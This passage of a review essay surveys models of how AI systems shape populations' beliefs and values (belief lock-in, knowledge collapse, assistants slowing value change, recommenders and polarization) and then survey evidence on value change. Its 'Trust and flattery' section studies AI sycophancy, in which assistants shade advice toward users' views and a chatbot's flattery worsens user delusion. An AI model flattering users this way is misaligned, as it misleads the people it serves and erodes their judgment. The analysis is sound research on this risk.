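Unlike the second model, the one in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lets people become more or less sure of themselves. Each person measures some unknown quantity every round, with random error. She combines all her measurements so far with the AI's latest answer, giving more weight to whichever carries more confidence after discounting the AI's confidence by a trust factor. People talk only to the AI, which combines their reported beliefs by the same method, with its own trust factor for people.

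Each person mistakes the AI's answer for an independent second opinion. Suppose Ana tells the AI what she thinks. Its answer includes her view, but she treats the answer as fresh support and becomes more confident. She reports her higher confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone, including her, so people count the same evidence repeatedly.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much confidence survives a round trip. Say that 100 people each report one unit of confidence. If the AI trusts each of them at 0.1, its answer carries 10 units. If they each trust the AI at 0.1, they each add one unit to their own confidence, so one unit has gone out and one has come back. In general, a round trip multiplies the borrowed confidence by

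(N − 1) × the AI's trust in people × people's trust in the AI,

where N is the number of people plus one for the AI. Qiu and colleagues prove that if this number is 1 or less, beliefs are certain to approach the truth eventually. If it is more than 1, the probability that they do so is zero.

With N at 101 and both trust levels at 0.1, the number is 1, so the group is on the threshold and still learns the truth. If both trust levels rise to 0.11, the number becomes 1.21. After a hundred rounds, each person is as confident as about 750,000 measurements would justify, although the whole group has made only 10,000. New measurements hardly change anyone's beliefs, and the influence of the early ones never fades.

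### How wrong the false beliefs are

The theorem proves that beliefs miss the truth but doesn't bound the gap, which can be tiny. Suppose only people take measurements and their errors are independent. With trust at 0.11, the belief the group locks in typically differs from the truth by about 2% of the error in a single measurement. A person working alone would need roughly 2,100 measurements to do as well. Even if everyone trusts the AI completely, the group ends near the average of everyone's first measurement or two, which is a good estimate when there are a hundred people.

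"False" in this theorem therefore means "not exactly right". The group goes badly wrong only if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues give the example of geocentrism, the belief that the sun and planets go round the earth. If a society had locked in that belief before anyone built a telescope, later observations would have done little to change it.

With a million users, crossing the threshold takes a trust of only 0.001 on each side, because the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it instead treated the average user's view as a single opinion, its trust in each person would be 1/(N − 1), the number of people would cancel out, and confidence could grow only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less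 than a talk with five friends.

People would also have to remain unaware that the AI learns from its users. Someone who knew this could discount the AI's agreement with her, although she couldn't easily tell how much of its answer came from her and how much from others who had already heard her view through the AI.

Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that varies between people and changes slowly, as long as the number stays above 1 by some fixed margin. If trust falls far enough, however, the group recovers from lock-in. Suppose that after those hundred rounds both trust levels drop from 0.11 to 0.09. The borrowed confidence now shrinks by 19% on each round trip, and within another hundred rounds real evidence outweighs it again. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data might also prevent lock-in, but they leave open how strong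 these forces are.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, find a similar threshold for errors that pass between people and a retrained AI. The errors die out if a single amplification factor is below one and grow if it is above one. In their basic equations, if people correct 10% of the error they hear each round and get 30% of their information from the AI, errors grow only if people magnify what they pass on by more than about 16%. If people repeated errors without magnifying them, any amount of checking would make the errors die out. How quickly developers retrain the AI affects how fast errors grow or die out, but not which of the two happens.

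### Losing the unusual views

All of these models represent each person by a single number, so they may not show a loss of variety. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) observes that language models tend to produce output near the centre of what they learned from. In his model, people decide whether going beyond what everyone knows is worth the effort, and public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent contributions. If AI makes typical answers easy enough to get, fewer people look for unusual ones, and those disappear from public knowledge even though nobody has refuted them.

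The narrowing can be fast. If views follow a bell curve and an AI returns only those within one standard deviation of the average, the views it returns have just over half the original spread. If people then adopted those views and a new AI repeated the process, the spread would shrink again.

Peterson's point holds even when a question has no true answer. The Decoder, a news site on AI, quotes his example of someone who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". That answer leaves out every other explanation, though it isn't wrong. An AI could likewise describe the typical moral view accurately and leave out the dissenters, who in 1800 included the people who rejected slavery.

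In a later model, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, people add a little to what everyone knows when they work something out for themselves, but not when they take an AI's advice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the collapse depends on how readily people cut back their effort when they have AI advice, which nobody has measured, and on the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge itself. That assumption looks very doubtful for mathematics and science, but more plausible for values, where people may need to work through a hard choice themselves before they can honestly say what they think of it.

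### When there is no true answer

The editor adds its own view, so it can move a population to a view that no member held at the start. The AIs in the second and third models can only return the starting beliefs or measurements that people put in.

The two kinds of AI can be indistinguishable if judged only by how much they reduce polarization. In the earlier example of two equal types, with an anchoring of 0.1 and 99% of contacts within their own type, 85% of the gap remains without AI. The editor with m at 0.9 reduces this to 48%. An AI that reports the plain average of everyone's views also reduces it to 48% if people give it a tenth of the weight they don't keep on their anchors. But reporting the average leaves the population's mean where it was, while an editor with n at 1 moves the mean nearly halfway from its starting point to 1.

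The model with the editor doesn't depend on what is true, so it applies as well to values as to factual beliefs, provided the values fit on a scale. One could check whether n is correct on a factual question, but there may be nothing to check it against on a moral one, and calling n "neutral" doesn't make it neutral. Researchers can still compare messages before and after editing to see whether the AI changes what people say, without taking a view about who is right.

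If there is no true answer, the second model has no error to measure, but each person's views still carry some weight. Equal weights were correct in that model because everyone's information was equally good. For values, equal weights would need a political principle to justify them, such as that each person's values count the same, and some people would reject that principle. Even for those who accept it, the result about speed still applies, so a fast AI can't be relied on to keep influence close to equal unless its designers know who will use it.

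The argument for local AIs is weaker, because it depends on one group knowing more about each topic. It may still hold for questions that mostly concern one group, such as how a religious community should run its own schools. Even then, the whole population still ends up with one view on each topic in this model, and local AIs affect only whose view it is.

If there is no truth about values, nobody in the third model can be locked into a false belief, but the double counting remains. People would grow increasingly certain of their values because an adviser that seemed independent kept agreeing with them, when much of what it said repeated what it had learned from them. If the model's measurements stand for experiences that bear on a person's values, such as raising a child or living among foreigners, each new experience would change her values less than the one before, until she almost stopped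 revising them.

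## Models of AI that adapts to each person or selects whom they hear

A personal assistant learns from one user, so it doesn't spread a view of its own or an average of many people's views. It can still influence that user, because it bases its advice on what they have valued so far. In the main model, such assistants mostly make people's values change more slowly, without keeping everyone where they started. Feeds and recommender systems adapt by choosing which people and articles each user hears from, which can split a population into camps or bring its views together.

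### An assistant that learns its user's past values

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. All three work at Google DeepMind. Each person has values V, and her assistant has a picture of those values, M. The environment supplies a third set, E, the values that would serve her best under current conditions. E might drift as a population ages or jump after a technological breakthrough. Leaving out other people and random changes, the model is

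rate of change of V = p (M − V) + w (E − V)

rate of change of M = r (V − M).

Here w is how fast the person learns from experience, r is how fast the assistant updates its picture of her, and p is how strongly the assistant pulls her back towards that picture. The pull arises because she relies on advice that fits the person she used to be.

Suppose E moves at a steady speed v. After a while V and M move at the same speed, with V some way behind E and M behind V. The assistant's picture moves at speed v only if it is v/r behind the person, so it pulls her back with a force of p × v/r. Her own learning has to overcome that pull and also carry her forward at speed v. Her lag behind the environment is therefore

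(p + r) / (r w) × v.

At the paper's default settings (p = r = 0.1 and w = 0.05), she lags by 40 steps' worth of change, compared with 20 without the assistant. The lag would be 22 if the assistant learned ten times faster and 220 if it learned ten times more slowly.

The lag also grows if the assistant filters what she learns about the world. If half of her learning is about the assistant's picture of her instead of the real environment, the default lag rises from 40 to 90.

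When the environment stops changing, M catches up with V and the assistant's pull vanishes. The only resting point is then V = E, with or without an assistant. At the default settings, she still converges to E with an assistant, but her remaining distance halves about every 32 steps instead of every 14. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the system recovers from any single shock for any positive settings.

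The term "value lock-in" therefore somewhat overstates the result. The paper describes a population with a pull of 0.5 as trapped after a large shock, but its simulation ends 120 steps later. With the default learning rates, the two equations imply that people would have covered about 63% of the distance by then and would halve the rest about every 90 steps. Whether that delay is serious depends on whether a step is a day or a year, which the model doesn't specify.

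The model also leaves out any way for the assistant to help. The assistant never points out a bad argument or reports a change in the environment, so when the environment drifts, a stronger pull can only do harm.

### Why subcultures disappear

Now suppose that Ana lives in a community where the best value is +1 and Cara in one where it is −1, and that each gives the other's values as much weight as her own learning. If Ana is at x and Cara at −x, Ana's learning pulls her up in proportion to 1 − x, and Cara's influence pulls her down in proportion to 2x. These pulls balance when x is 1/3, so Ana settles at +1/3 and Cara at −1/3. If social influence were ten times as strong as learning, they would settle at about +0.05 and −0.05.

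Tomašev and colleagues call this normative mode collapse and list it among the main risks. But the result doesn't depend on the assistant's pull. It is the same as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model with the two local optima as anchors. Assistants also slow the collapse. At the default settings, the part of Ana and Cara's difference that eventually disappears halves about every 14 steps with assistants and about every 5 without them.

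Assistants do change the endpoint if developers give them values of their own. A developer might train every assistant to follow a written constitution, as Anthropic does. In the model, this adds a pull of strength c from a fixed set of values, C, to the equation for M. The assistant's picture then settles between its user's values and C, and the user feels a pull towards C of strength

p c / (r + c).

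This works like a stubborn source that everyone hears through her own assistant. With c at 0.1 and C at 0, Ana and Cara settle at plus and minus 0.25. Even with no contact with each other, they would settle at plus and minus 0.5 instead of plus and minus 1. A constitution at 0.5 would also move their average to 0.25. Assistants that learned faster from their users (a higher r) would weaken the effect, because C would have less influence on them.

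Links between assistants can have a similar effect. Developers train AI systems partly on text that other AI systems wrote, so Tomašev and colleagues also let the assistants' pictures of their users converge. If the assistants learn from one another much faster than from their users, then with the default settings two people who have never met end up close to plus and minus one-third, the same positions Ana and Cara reached through direct contact.

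### Trust and flattery

People can stop using an assistant that no longer suits them. In the model, the probability that a person hands a task to her assistant is exp(−5 × gap²), where the gap is the distance between V and M. At a gap of 0.5, the probability is 29%. This safeguard is weaker than it seems, because in a steadily changing environment the gap is v/r however strongly the assistant pulls. An assistant that keeps its user's values far behind the changes in her environment can therefore match her as well as one that hardly affects her, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

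People plausibly judge assistants this way. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,000 people, who preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy.

Sycophancy makes it harder for a person to notice that their assistant is out of date. The model represents this by multiplying the 5 in the formula by 1 − s, where s is the assistant's sycophancy. When s is 0.9, a person whose assistant is 0.5 out of date still uses it 88% of the time. Personalisation may make this worse, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement in some models.

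However, the pull p in the main equations doesn't depend on how much people use their assistants. Flattery therefore changes how many tasks a person hands to an out-of-date assistant, but not how her values change. A model of flattery's effect on values would have to link p to usage.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) connects flattery directly to what people choose. Two users start a distance D apart on a question with a true answer. The AI has evidence about the answer but shades its advice towards each user's leaning, and the users discount the shading they expect. If each underestimates it by u, advice changes the distance between their choices by

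weight on the advice × (2u − D).

Two users move closer together if they correctly judge how far the AI has shaded its advice toward their own views. If each underestimates the shading by an amount u, they converge less, and they move apart if u is more than half of D, the initial distance between them. For example, if D is 0.4 and each user gives the advice a weight of one-half, the distance shrinks to 0.2 when u is zero and grows to 0.5 when u is 0.3. On a moral question, the advice may contain flattery but no shared evidence, and then nothing in it would bring the two users together.

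Flattery may also reinforce itself. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a model by Gallacher in which a chatbot's sycophancy responds to its user's satisfaction, and this feedback makes the user become delusional faster.

### Slower institutions and a proposed remedy

So far E has moved independently of what people think, but laws and institutions partly follow public values. Tomašev and colleagues add a pull from the population's average values on E. If outside forces alone would move E at speed v₀, and q is how strongly institutions respond to people, E moves at

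v₀ / [1 + (q/w)(1 + p/r)].

When q equals w, society changes at half the outside speed without assistants, because people slow down institutions. With assistants, it changes at a third of the outside speed, because assistants also slow down people.

A survey that compared people's values with the laws they live under would miss most of this effect. The lag between people and their institutions is 10 times v₀ without assistants and about 13 times with them. This increase is much smaller than when E moved independently, because the institutions have slowed down too.

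As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues let the assistant adapt by weakening its pull while its user is far from E and restoring it once she has caught up. This alone can backfire, because the assistant's picture of her values stays near her old ones, so the restored pull draws her back toward them. They therefore also make the assistant learn faster while she is far from E.

To do this, the assistant has to know what the best values are and measure how far its user is from them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need a substitute signal. Whoever chose that signal would have to decide which changes in people's values count as progress, which is the kind of decision that a proposal to protect the process was supposed to avoid.

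### What if there is no best set of values?

In a fixed environment, the model meets every condition for a stable endpoint except endorsement, which it leaves out. It meets them only because the modellers put E into the equations. E plays the same role as the ox's true weight in a contest to guess it, so the model is not evidence that real values have an endpoint.

E is also a doubtful standard. It represents whatever works well under current conditions, and in a slave society an abolitionist might count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish healthy changes from harmful ones. They mention the erosion of human rights protections as a case where attachment to past values might protect people. The adaptive assistant would fail in that case because it would hold less firmly to past values as the new norms arrived.

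Without E, assistants affect where people's values end up. Suppose w is zero and a year abroad moves Ana's values by 0.2. Her assistant pulls her back while it slowly learns about the change, until they meet partway. She keeps r/(p + r) of the shift, which is half at the default settings and about 9% if the assistant learns ten times more slowly. So the claim that assistants alter only the speed of change depends on assuming that people's values are moving toward a definite endpoint.

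E could instead stand for the values each person would reach through her own experience and reflection. That avoids a single standard for everyone, and assistants would again only delay her in reaching those values. But it assumes that her reflection could lead to only one set of values, and Carlsmith's point about the order in which people meet arguments gives reason to doubt that.

### Ranking that favours like-minded people

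Whether subcultures survive also depends on who listens to whom. When Tomašev and colleagues simulated ten groups in a random network, the groups blended into one. Separate clusters formed when everyone instead reconnected every ten steps to the ten people whose values were closest to their own. Social media platforms do something similar when they rank posts by what each user is likely to enjoy.

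Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, added such a ranking to the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, in which people meet in random pairs. They made the chance that a person meets someone whose opinion is d away proportional to 1/d^g. If g is 0, a person is equally likely to meet anyone. If g is 1, they are twice as likely to meet someone 0.1 away as someone 0.2 away, and if g is 2, four times as likely.

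Stronger ranking produced more camps in simulations with 500 people. With a bound of 0.32, people formed one camp without ranking and nearly always two when g was 1.6. With a bound of 0.2, the number of camps rose from two to almost three. With a bound above 0.4, everyone still ended in one camp, but this took a very long time. Sîrbu and colleagues draw a curve as a guide to their results for a bound of 0.4. It rises from 35 meetings per person without ranking to about 95 when g is 1 and 1,900 when g is 1.5.

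Agreement takes so long because most meetings are between people who already agree and so barely change each other's views. The same slowdown occurs without a confidence bound, so it probably applies to any model in which people compromise. A population could therefore look fragmented for generations while moving toward consensus.

The opposite result is possible if people move away from opinions they dislike. Keeping opponents apart could then reduce conflict, though Sîrbu and colleagues suggest this without testing it.

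Ranking can also protect people from propaganda. Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues (2023), in *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments*, added media sources with fixed positions. With one extremist source at 0 and a bound of 0.5, the whole population adopted the source's position. With a narrower bound, stronger ranking produced more camps but fewer extremists, because fewer people met those the source had already converted.

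With sources at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, ranking sometimes reduced the number of groups. Open-minded people could hear more than one source and kept wavering between them, so opinions spread out and never settled. Strong ranking made these people much less likely to hear the source farther from their own opinion, and they settled into fewer groups than under weak or moderate ranking.

A moderate source didn't reliably bring people together either. When people heard a source at 0.5 very often, those within its range moved to the centre so quickly that they were soon out of range of people nearer the ends, who then formed small extreme camps. Strong broadcasts left some cultures separate in Axelrod's model for much the same reason.

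Results like these support the argument in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) that nobody can say whether personalisation polarises people without studying mechanisms at the individual, local and global levels. Knowing only that personalisation has increased is not enough to predict whether polarisation will rise or fall.

### Recommenders that learn from clicks

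A recommender can divide people who never meet. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models one user reading news about an issue. Her opinion lies between −1 and 1, and every article takes a position of either −1 or 1. Each article influences her equally, whether or not she clicks on it, but she is more likely to click if she agrees. The recommender usually shows the side she has clicked on at a higher rate, and shows the other side a fraction e of the time.

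If a is the weight on her starting opinion and n the weight on each new article, her opinion comes to fluctuate around one of two averages:

[a × starting opinion ± n (1 − 2e)] / (a + n).

With a and n both at 0.15 and e at 0.05, a user who starts at 0.3 ends up around 0.6 or −0.3. The outcome depends on chance, because a few early clicks can make it look to the recommender as if she prefers one side, and the articles it then shows her move her opinion to that side. If it chose articles at random, her opinion would average 0.15. Only a user with a strong enough starting opinion is sure to stay on her own side, which in this example means starting beyond 0.9 in either direction.

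Unlike people with biased assimilation, this user takes in every article without bias, and her preference shows only in what she clicks. If a whole population of such users started at 0, the recommender would move about half of them to 0.45 and the rest to −0.45, even though no user influenced another.

More random recommendations bring the two averages closer together but reduce clicks. If e rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the user who would have ended at 0.6 ends at 0.4, and her click rate falls from 77% to 60%. A company that earns money from clicks therefore has a reason to keep the camps apart, even if it has no interest in the issue.

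The model leaves out moderate articles and other people. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated many users and a wider range of content. Populations that started neutral were more likely to polarise, but the recommender didn't further polarise those that were already polarised. Neutral content reduced polarisation when few different positions were on offer. So did viral content, which the recommender shows to a user because it is popular with others, regardless of that user's history.

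### An oracle that reports the average

In *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, Rodrigo (2025) tested whether an AI that gives everyone the same answer would merge camps. The AI "oracle" answers questions with the average opinion of the whole community. Each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the oracle's answer and the mean opinion of everyone within their confidence bound.

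If everyone always listens to the oracle, a single camp forms, even if the oracle's weight is only 0.01. As with the stubborn newspaper, the shared pull keeps narrowing the largest gap until everyone can hear everyone else. With a bound of 0.30, the five people who started at 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 formed three camps, but an oracle with a weight of 0.1 brings them to agreement in seven rounds.

If people ignore the oracle whenever its answer is outside their bound, the same five people again end in three camps, because only the person in the middle is close enough to its answer to listen. In Rodrigo's simulations with 500 people, camps usually survived under this rule. They sometimes merged if the bound was wide and the oracle's weight was low, because people moved slowly enough to draw others in the same direction.

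An oracle can even create camps. With a bound of 0.40 and no oracle, the five people reach consensus. If they give an oracle a weight of 0.9 when it is within their bound, the people with opinions at 0.1 and 0.9 move almost to the centre in the first round, which leaves the two at the ends with nobody else within their bound. A weight of 0.9 is extreme, but the example shows how an oracle that draws moderates to the centre can cut off the people at the ends from everyone else.

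Rodrigo also gave some or all of the people direct evidence about a true answer. When everyone had evidence, they all found the truth, but an oracle they always listened to could delay them. In that case, they first agreed on the average opinion and then moved slowly towards the truth together, because listening to the oracle partly reduced the weight they gave the evidence. When only a few people had evidence, the oracle often helped by keeping those few connected to the rest. If 5% had evidence and people gave the oracle enough weight, the whole community could reach the truth.

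Only the results from models that don't assume a true answer clearly apply to values, and they depend on whether people accept a summary of public opinion that is far from their own view. Eder and colleagues found that people prefer like-minded assistants, which suggests that many wouldn't. If people choose an oracle whose answers already match their views, it can't connect them to anyone they weren't already willing to hear.

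## How people's values change without AI: group experiments and long-run surveys

Every model so far includes an assumption about how a person responds to a view unlike her own. She might move towards it, ignore it, move away from it, or move for a while and then return. Experiments can test these assumptions directly, but they usually last only an hour or so and often use questions of fact. Surveys track values over decades, but they are much better at showing that views changed than why.

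### What people do when they hear another opinion

In many experiments on opinion change, people give an answer, say how confident they are, see someone else's answer and then answer again. The review *Opinion Dynamics* describes a 2015 experiment of this kind by Chacoma and Zanette. People most often kept their own answer, less often moved part of the way towards the other one, and least often adopted it completely. Their choice depended on how their confidence compared with the other person's, and hardly at all on how far apart the two answers were. This result fits poorly with bounded-confidence models, in which only that distance matters.

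The results of an experiment on a political question fit those models better. In 2021, Balietti and colleagues studied opinions about redistributing wealth in an artificial social media setting, and people's views converged more with those of peers they felt close to. Feeling close to someone isn't quite the same as holding a similar opinion. Still, the distance between opinions may matter more when an opinion shows which side somebody is on, as opinions about values often do, unlike numerical estimates.

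Noah Friedkin and Francesco Bullo write in a 2017 paper, cited in *Countering Election Sway*, that the Friedkin-Johnsen model's long experimental record is unique. In Friedkin's tests, small groups discuss a problem, such as how good the odds should be before somebody takes a gamble. Members record their opinions before and after, and report how much weight they gave to each other person. The model is then used to predict the final opinions from the starting ones and the reported weights. Some groups finish without agreeing, which anchoring can explain and plain averaging can't, at least if the discussion has run its course. But a member who notices that her opinion ended up near someone else's may report for that reason that he influenced her, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The record is also long partly because the model's inventors put so much effort into testing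 it.

Two well-known experiments tested whether influence makes groups more accurate. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer six factual questions five times each, on subjects such as Swiss geography and crime. Students who saw other people's answers drew closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimates didn't improve. In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola put 1,360 people into online networks to make numerical estimates. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the average estimate became more accurate, because people who started near the truth revised their answers least and so pulled the others towards them. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group tended to move towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

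Both results fit the averaging model, where Ana gained influence just by becoming harder to persuade. They only partly apply to values. When people estimate a fact, reluctance to change their answer is a rough sign of knowledge. On a moral question it may reflect only stubbornness, but the most stubborn people would still have the most influence on where the group ended up.

Under averaging, influence also grows in proportion to numbers, so a view held by 20% of equally trusted contacts gets 20% of the weight a person gives those contacts. Experimental results differ on this. When people have no strong view beforehand, a few voices can have a large effect, and each additional voice adds less. When people already hold a view, a minority may have less influence than its share, and some people shift only if nearly everyone around them disagrees. I expect this second pattern to be closer to the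 truth for most adults, because they already have values. That would make it hard for a new moral minority to persuade others. But Solomon Asch found in his conformity experiments that a single dissenter greatly weakens the pull of a majority.

### Do people move away from those they dislike?

Models with hostile ties assume that people move away from their opponents' opinions. Károly Takács, Andreas Flache and Michael Mäs tested this in experiments published in 2016. In one, they showed participants opinions at various distances from their own and recorded how the participants' opinions changed. Participants were more likely to move towards the other opinion than away from it. According to *Opinion Dynamics*, neither a large distance nor dislike of the source reliably pushed people away. In a 2024 follow-up, Keijzer and colleagues found weak evidence that people moved away, and only when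 strong disagreement was combined with ideological difference.

There is also some evidence that people can move away from views they oppose. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported that correcting a political misperception could strengthen it, which became known as the backfire effect. In a 2018 field experiment on Twitter, Bail and colleagues used bots to show people posts from the other political side, and conservatives became more extreme. But later work has found that backfire is far from universal, and researchers can't yet predict when it will happen. There is little support for a model that depends on people always moving away from everyone they disagree with.

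Groups can move apart without people being repelled by opposing views. An experiment by Mäs and Flache (2013) suggested that exchanging arguments is enough, because people prefer to take up arguments for the side they already favour. In a more lifelike experiment, Hobolt and colleagues (2024) had a representative UK sample discuss immigration policy over Zoom. Participants who talked with like-minded people came away with more extreme opinions and more hostility to the other side, while those in politically mixed groups became less hostile. On this evidence, one-sided conversation seems a more likely mechanism for polarization than repulsion.

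Immigration is at least a subject where values matter, but a change after one video call could disappear by the following week, and the anchored models predict that it would. To find out which changes last, we need surveys that span years.

### Are countries' values converging?

The World Values Survey has surveyed people around the world since 1981. By 2022 it had covered 76 countries at least twice, and 40 of its questions about values had appeared in all seven rounds. The standard deviation of countries' average answers to a question measures how far apart the countries are. If it grows over time, countries are diverging on that question.

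The spread of views grew on 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first round and the last, it rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. The seven questions on which views diverged fastest all concern how far individuals may depart from what their group expects of them. On these questions, averages in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

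Australia and Pakistan diverged sharply. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. If these were the only two countries in the world, neither averaging nor fixed anchors could have produced this result, because both figures ended outside the initial range of 32% to 39%. Either the countries repelled each other or something other than mutual influence changed their people's starting views. The experiments give little reason to favour repulsion between individuals. But they don't test whether governments or religious movements define a nation's values in opposition to the West, a different kind of repulsion that may well be stronger.

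Nearby countries have meanwhile become more alike. The statistical link between how close two countries are on the map and how similar their values are roughly doubled over the seven rounds. *United in Diversity*, which used surveys from 1992 to 2011, similarly found that European Union countries' values grew closer the longer they had been members. Countries whose citizens agree more with one another also tend to differ more from the rest of the world. For example, Sweden and Norway have a fairly strong consensus on divorce and abortion, and China and Ghana have a consensus on different values.

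Agreement within regions and growing differences between them resemble the outcome of Axelrod's model, where neighbours become identical and separate cultures survive. I think the resemblance is only weak evidence that countries influence each other's values, because neighbouring countries often share a religion, trade with each other and get rich at about the same time. Their values could therefore become more alike even if nobody in one country influenced anyone in another.

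### How the choice of measure decides the answer

Other researchers using the same survey have found convergence, parallel movement or a mixture. Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, compared 18 countries, chosen to represent the world's cultures, in the late 1990s and the early 2010s. The countries converged on the qualities people want in children, moving away from religion and obedience towards independence and responsibility. They diverged on homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide. They stayed about as far apart on the importance of work, family, friends, leisure and religion.

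The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic development leads people to care more about self-expression and less about obedience to the group, mainly as generations who grew up in security replace their elders. *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture* tested this idea with data on 495,011 people in 110 countries, born between 1900 and 1999. Younger generations were more individualistic, as Inglehart predicted. But roughly half of the variation between countries came from lasting differences in where each one started. Countries can therefore all move in the same direction for a century without their values becoming more similar.

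These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "converging" can mean several things. In Canada and Hong Kong, income per head rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. Over the same period, average answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), changed as follows:

| | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
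| Difference | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Canada's average divided by Hong Kong's | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Hong Kong and Canada both became more tolerant. The difference between their ratings grew by half, so they diverged by that measure, but the ratio of their ratings did not change. The difference is the usual measure, and I think the better one here, since the zero on a rating scale is fairly arbitrary. On another question, the two places converged. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

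Whether surveys show convergence or divergence also depends on the period they cover. Suppose approval of something rises along an S-shaped curve, from almost nobody to almost everybody, and one country follows the same curve 30 years after another. The gap between them might grow from 11 percentage points to 64 over 35 years, then shrink back to 11 over the next 35. A researcher with data from only the first half would report divergence, even though both countries would end up with nearly the same level of approval. Hong Kong in 2020 was slightly below where Canada had been in 2000, so a delay of a little over 20 years would fit this pattern. Pakistan's growing attachment to obedience doesn't fit it, unless that trend later reverses.

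Most of the global divergence happened in the earlier rounds. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Kaasa and Minkov started in the mid-1990s with fewer countries, which may be why they found convergence on the qualities people want in children, even though the longer record shows divergence on obedience.

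Finally, the spread of national averages gives equal weight to New Zealand and India, and it leaves out disagreement inside each country. That disagreement has grown in some countries and shrunk in others. It has grown in the United States, where clusters of people grouped by their answers on political issues were further apart in 2024 than in 1988. The gap widened mostly between 2008 and 2020.

Very few real populations look like the end states of the models, such as consensus or two opposed camps. The European Social Survey asks people to place themselves on scales from 0 to 10, and Gestefeld and colleagues (2022) found that the answers often form five peaks, with one in the middle, one at each end, and one between the middle and each end. *Opinion Dynamics* adds that these distributions change less from year to year than they differ between countries or topics, so the pattern seems quite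 stable.

### Do adults change their minds for good?

The World Values Survey interviews new people each time, so it can't show whether any individual changed their mind. A panel study can, because it interviews the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analyzed 183 measures of attitudes and habits from US General Social Survey panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. People in these panels answered the same questions three times, about two years apart.

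Kiley and Vaisey compared two accounts of how people's survey answers change over time. In active updating, a person adjusts her last answer, so each change carries over to later answers. This resembles the averaging model. In settled dispositions, she has a fixed tendency and strays from it only temporarily, which resembles models with fixed anchors.

The two accounts imply different results in the third interview. If changes last, a person's second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If they don't last, the first and second answers should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey estimated the second answer's share of the two answers' combined predictive weight, which would be 0.5 if everyone is settled and near 1 if changes last. For most questions, the share was between 0.5 and 0.6.

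For example, 2,259 people said in three interviews whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. Suppose all 257 had settled views and had given one untypical answer, which was as likely to be the first as the second. About 129 of them should then have repeated their second answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This is probably too low, because some of the expected 129 would also have changed their minds for good. If everyone who had done so kept the new answer and the rest split evenly, only about 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample, changed their minds for good.

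Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 measures, and their estimate of the share of people who changed lastingly never exceeded 5%. Changes lasted more often when they involved other people or objects. Someone who starts going to church, for example, makes friends there who expect her next week. Switching party was more durable than switching between liberal and conservative. Attitudes on gay rights were an exception, with lasting change on all six questions at a time when the issue was constantly in the news.

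Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* and reached a stronger conclusion. They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 cases. The settled account fitted better in 71% of them and updating in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home.

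Four years is a short time, though. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used panels from five countries, some of which followed people for decades, and allowed each person to drift slowly in one direction. This account fitted best for 297 of 428 measures, the settled account for 112, and step-by-step updating for none. So most measures show lasting change, but it is slow, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Someone who drifted in the same direction at that rate for 60 years would move by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is less than half the typical difference between two people picked at random.

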